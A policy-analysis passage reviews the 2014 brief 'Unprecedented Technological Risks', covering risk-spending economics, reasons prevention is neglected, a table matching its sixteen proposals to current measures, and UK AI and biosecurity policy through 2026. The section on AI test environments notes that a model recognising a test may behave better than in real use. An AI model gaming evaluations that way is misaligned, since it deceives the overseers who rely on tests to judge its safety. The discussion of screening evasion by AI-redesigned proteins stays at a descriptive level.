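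But the best amount to spend was zero in a third of Jones's simulations. This happens when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Spending nothing would be best in his main scenario if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. He had to assume how effective the spending would be, because nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes. So the case for prevention needs some evidence that the measures work, even though it doesn't depend on counting future generations.

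In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticize the study of existential risk more broadly. They call existing approaches "not yet fit for purpose" and think they may even increase harm. The unsolved problems they list include imprecise definitions, inadequate tools for assessing risk, and the dangers of taking exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe. In a later version (2024), they add that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value, and that this definition relies on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions most people don't share.

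The complaint about values applies to the argument from Sagan's 500 trillion people, but much less to Shulman and Thornley's method, which relies on what ordinary citizens pay for their own safety. The complaint about methods is harder to answer, because the probabilities still come from a conference poll or from people already worried about the subject. But a government that rejected every such estimate would still have to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing also involves a guess about the risk.

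### Four reasons for neglect

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" gives four reasons to expect too little effort on prevention despite its value. Beckstead and Ord repeat all four in their chapter.

Safety from a global catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it pays. Suppose a country with 4% of world output would suffer 4% of the loss. If it removed the whole risk alone, it would bear the full cost but gain only about $9 billion of the $233 billion. It would therefore turn down a $10 billion programme that returned $23 to the world for every dollar spent. Countries could agree to share the cost, but "Unprecedented Technological Risks" warns that for some threats even one country that didn't comply could cause severe problems.

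Free-riding explains less about large countries if Shulman and Thornley are right. By their calculation, the United States would gain $646 billion from a $400 billion package even if no other country contributed. Free-riding could explain why it might refuse to pay $1 trillion for the same reduction in risk, which they think only a coalition should pay, but not why it refuses the cheaper package. Either their estimates are too generous or something else is holding the government back.

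Prevention may be neglected partly because these risks lack precedent, since people tend to notice a type of disaster after one has happened. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" also argues that in an ordinary market, a few speculators who take an unusual danger seriously can affect its price. Governments paying for a public good have to agree on what it is worth, which is much harder without past cases. Yet a precedent doesn't guarantee action either. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, but Shulman and Thornley still think the United States spends too little on preventing pandemics.

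Regulation also burdens a few companies and the regulators, while its benefits are spread thinly across everybody else. Companies therefore have a strong reason to lobby against it, but the public has little reason to lobby for it, particularly because people can't see the disasters it prevents, such as pandemics.

The last reason is that many of the people who would benefit haven't been born and can't vote. For near-term dangers, this looks like the weakest of the four. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the United States prevented a catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people alive in 2025. Short election cycles, which the brief includes under the same heading, probably matter more, because a politician can leave office long before a safety programme shows results. Thorstad doubts that new institutions could fix this completely, since voters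 might reject a government much more patient than they are.

Some of these reasons apply to AI better than others. Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 50%, and most of today's voters should still be alive then, so future generations' lack of a vote explains little about why AI risk is neglected. AI risks are also only partly unprecedented, because regulators can learn from smaller incidents such as the recent intrusions by AI agents.

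The public good problem applies well to AI, and competition makes it worse. Developers bear part of the risk, since a global catastrophe would kill their staff too. But the staff of a company with 5,000 employees make up less than a millionth of the people at risk, while the company may keep much of the profit from releasing a system first. Jones calls the resulting risks to everyone else "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Shulman and Thornley add that the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, so caution at most companies may not be enough.

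This also gives a careful company a reason to want regulation, because a rule that binds its rivals lets it slow down without falling behind. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Lobbying over AI is therefore less one-sided than the brief's third reason suggests, though a company that supports regulation in general may still oppose a particular bill. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans.

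## The sixteen recommendations and what became of them

SB 1047 would have put specific duties on the developers of one technology. In 2014, "Unprecedented Technological Risks" treated most measures of that kind as premature. Its list of proposals calls many of the risks "too unknown and in some cases too far off" for anyone to be confident in policies against a specific outcome. It therefore recommends that governments start by learning more and building safety into their institutions, so that they can act quickly once a danger becomes clearer. Later they could reduce the risks directly, by limiting dangerous research or making it safer, keeping it from malicious people, and preparing to respond if a disaster happened anyway.

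"Unprecedented Technological Risks" doesn't apply this order very strictly. It puts screening by DNA synthesis companies in the longer-term group, although it notes that companies could already buy the software for it.

| Stage | Proposal | Nearest existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Pay scientists and engineers to report on risks from their own fields | AI Security Institute research grants |
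| Learning | Add unprecedented risks to horizon scanning and risk registers | UK National Risk Register and Chronic Risks Analysis |
| Learning | Commission an independent review like Stern's | International AI Safety Report |
| Governance | Make institutions accountable to future generations | Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 |
| Governance | Foster a safety culture like the nuclear industry's | Safety commitments that 16 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 |
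| Governance | Create a government contact point for anonymous safety reports | EU AI Office's reporting channel |
| Governance | Require dangerous laboratories to insure against catastrophe | Compulsory insurance for nuclear operators |
| Longer term | Give a government body oversight of public funding for the riskiest research | US order of May 2025 on research that makes pathogens more dangerous |
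| Longer term | Register all researchers in particularly dangerous areas | US security checks on people with access to listed pathogens |
| Longer term | Make DNA synthesis companies screen orders and customers | UK screening guidance of 2024 |
| Longer term | Offer developing countries safe technology in return for monitoring | Biological Weapons Convention's promise of technical cooperation, without the monitoring |
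| Longer term | Forecast world events and technological disasters, partly with prediction markets | Cosmic Bazaar, a British government forecasting platform |
| Longer term | Fund broad-spectrum vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics | Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations |
| Longer term | Subsidise safe virtual environments for developing and testing AI | AI Security Institute's testing software |
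| Longer term | Build early-warning systems for biological threats, especially at ports | UK biosurveillance programme |
| Longer term | Write emergency plans for the most extreme scenarios | UK national pandemic exercise |

Only the subsidy for virtual environments is specific to AI, and nothing on the list is specific to geoengineering or distributed manufacturing. The brief's summary also suggests that a country could propose UN guidance on how governments should be open and accountable about dangerous new technology, but this idea is not on the list.

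A match in the table isn't evidence that the brief influenced anybody. Some of the measures are older than the brief. Britain has made nuclear operators insure themselves since the 1960s, and Welsh ministers introduced their future generations bill two months before the brief came out. For newer measures, officials tend to give other reasons. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes Britain's largest ever pandemic exercise as one of several improvements in line with the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations.

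### Risk registers

The UK government had published a register of national risks since 2008, so "Unprecedented Technological Risks" was asking for new entries in an existing document. The latest edition, the government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the public version of a classified assessment. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They consider accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and attacks over the next two.

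The brief's estimate of a 0.1% risk per year would fit on the likelihood scale. It comes to about 0.5% over five years, which falls in the second-lowest band (0.2% to 1%). The impact scale fits less well. It stops at 5, a score that officials already give to a national power cut, so a disaster that killed a billion people couldn't score any higher. Because the likelihood scale covers only five years, officials could also give the lowest likelihood score today to a technology that will become dangerous in twenty years, however bad the eventual danger. The brief had called for "appropriate timelines", presumably to avoid this.

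Officials handle AI separately, as a "chronic" risk, one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, focuses on the most capable AI models and acknowledges that progress may outpace safety measures. It also covers biased outputs, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. "Chronic" suits several of these problems but is an odd label for the brief's AI scenarios, in which a country quickly gains a decisive lead or an accident happens suddenly.

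In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the science department's own AI risk register already included them. So the government plans for the possibility, but businesses, charities and local emergency planners use the national register.

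The 2026 guide covers pandemics much more fully. It gives a new pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years and the top impact score, and assumes that up to half the population could fall ill. Before Covid-19, planners had based their worst case on influenza. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, researchers affiliated with the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out that the register had forecast at most 100 deaths from other emerging diseases.

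### An independent review

The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review compared the cost of cutting emissions, about 1% of world output a year, with the cost of doing nothing, which he put at 5% to 20%. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" proposed a similar review of all such risks that would also recommend policies.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of the AI summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* says that more than thirty countries support the second edition and mentions growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

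Bengio's team reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI but doesn't recommend policies or compare their costs and benefits. A finance minister couldn't learn from the report whether a billion-pound safety programme was worth the money. Stern tried to answer that kind of question about climate change, but he had decades of measurements to work from. Anybody attempting the same for AI would have to guess how much risk the spending removes, as Jones did. Bengio's team can at least update its report regularly, whereas a single large review of AI would be out of date within months.

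### Anonymous reporting

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* proposed a government contact point where scientists and engineers could report safety concerns anonymously. It would resemble an anti-terrorism hotline but also take reports of possible accidents and side effects, and its staff would have the expertise to respond quickly.

British whistleblowing law protects workers who report dangers, but it doesn't provide an expert to hear their concerns. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not dismiss or punish a worker for reporting, in the public interest, a reasonable belief that somebody's health or safety is in danger. The worker can report to the employer or, under stricter conditions, to an outside body on an official list. If the employer retaliates, the worker can bring a claim before an employment tribunal. Staying anonymous makes such a claim harder to win, because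 the worker has to show that the employer knew who made the report.

The EU's AI Office comes closer to the proposal. In November 2025 it opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to give their staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. It also protects staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is millions of times lower than the brief's, which makes it much more useful, because staff are more likely to see signs of a medium-sized disaster than of a global one. However, both channels cover only AI, while the brief's hotline was for every dangerous field, including virology.

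### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make a laboratory pay for some of the danger it creates. An insurer would charge more for riskier experiments, so the laboratory could save money by choosing safer ones or taking better precautions.

The premiums could be enormous. In 2014 the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with contagious and virulent flu strains would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths a year. If an insurer had to pay $1 million per death, even the lower figure would mean a premium of $2 billion a year before any profit. No flu laboratory could afford that, so the rule would amount to a ban. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch avian flu research that the brief cites as an example of dangerous work, thought the risk was far smaller. An insurer would have no claims history to use in judging who was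 right.

Governments could make insurance affordable by capping liability, as they do for nuclear power. British law limits what a nuclear operator must pay after an accident, and the limit has been rising towards €1.2 billion. But a cap removes most of the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, which are the brief's main concern. A laboratory with $1 billion of cover would be insured for one sixteen-thousandth of what Covid-19 cost the United States, and its premium would reflect only that fraction.

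Cotton-Barratt, one of the brief's seven authors, returned to the idea in a 2016 paper on pricing the risks of this kind of research. British employers have to insure against injuries to their own staff, but that insurance doesn't cover the millions of other people a pandemic would reach.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from synthesis companies. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" recommended requiring these companies to use software to check every order for dangerous sequences, verify the customer's identity, and keep records in case of a suspected attack. Many large companies had screened orders voluntarily since about 2009, so the brief's contribution was to call for making screening mandatory.

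The UK government issued screening guidance in October 2024, but left compliance voluntary. Under a US framework from the same year, scientists with federal funding were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework and to add ways of enforcing it. Even if well enforced, a funding condition doesn't bind private buyers who take no federal money. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty.

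A legal duty would close the most obvious gap, where a terrorist looks for a company that doesn't screen, but other gaps would remain. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's developers fixed most of the problem, but about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesis machine doesn't have to place an order. The brief doesn't mention these machines, but Ord later proposed regulating them too.

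### Test environments for AI

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" recommended that governments subsidise virtual environments in which developers would test new AI systems by default. In these environments, often called sandboxes, a system that tries to delete files or attack a network damages only a copy.

Britain now pays for something similar through the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. The institute tests advanced models and publishes Inspect, a free program for running such tests in a sandbox. Companies also build their own sandboxes. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes keeping its most advanced training off the live internet and repeatedly testing the containment.

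The "by default" part is missing. The government offers to help companies with independent evaluation, which suggests that a developer can decline. The institute has found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have roughly the hacking skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Anybody can download an open model and run it without a sandbox, so its developer's tests protect the public only if the developer acts on the results before release. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in real use.

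### The authors' later proposals in Britain

Some of the brief's authors kept advising the British government, and their proposals became more detailed. Ord submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning during the Covid-19 pandemic. By then he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. His estimate was much more pessimistic than the brief's 10%, which also counted milder disasters.

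Ord's main complaint was that nobody in government was responsible for making sure that departments' plans for extreme risks were any good. He borrowed a solution from industry called "three lines of defence". Small units inside departments would manage the risks, a Deputy National Security Adviser would hold those departments to account, and an independent institute would audit the whole system. The AI unit would have three officials and the biological one six. The whole system would cost £8.26 million a year, and Ord said that philanthropists might pay part of it.

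Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, who gave evidence to the same inquiry for the Cambridge centre, called it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on individual hazards such as new technologies. A disease becomes a global catastrophe only if it breaks something people depend on, spreads through transport and human contact, and gets past efforts to contain it. They therefore recommended strengthening the power and food systems, which would help in many kinds of disaster. This is a stronger reason for treating the risks together than the brief gives, though it applies better to pandemics than to a country gaining a decisive lead in AI.

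In June 2021 Ord published *Future Proof* with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They again called for three lines of defence, with a government chief risk officer in charge, and for DNA screening. That December the Lords committee also recommended a chief risk officer. Ord may well have influenced the committee, which had read his evidence, but companies have had chief risk officers for decades and other witnesses could have suggested one.

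The government didn't adopt Ord's structure as he designed it. According to the Cabinet Office, each risk still has a lead department responsible for it, and since 2025 a single directorate has coordinated both long-term resilience and crisis response. Panels with independent chairs review the risk assessments, which covers part of what Ord wanted from his institute. The institute would also have audited how well departments manage the risks.

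The government has spent far more on biosecurity than Ord requested. Defence Online (2026) reports about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Both come under the Biological Security Strategy of 2023, which aims to make Britain resilient to biological threats by 2030. The money serves several of the brief's longer-term aims, but after Covid-19 the government had reason enough to prepare for pandemics without the brief.

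### Britain's position since November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. This concern came from his conversations with AI companies and the AI Security Institute, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The day before, the institute's leaders had written to him that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model reliably does what its developers want, as quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

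Burnham wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The second aim is close to the UN guidance that "Unprecedented Technological Risks" suggested in its summary and then dropped, though that guidance was more about governments' openness than companies'. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

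Burnham has not promised a law. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come first and has set no timetable for a bill. Ministers may not be ready to write one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

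Waiting for other countries is risky because the United States may not join. President Trump rejects the global AI rules that Burnham is seeking, according to Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*. Several of the leading AI companies are American, so this is a serious case of the problem described in the brief, where a single country doesn't comply. The G20 summit where Burnham hopes to reach agreement is also not until November 2027, and he has conceded that governments may have to start introducing safeguards before then.
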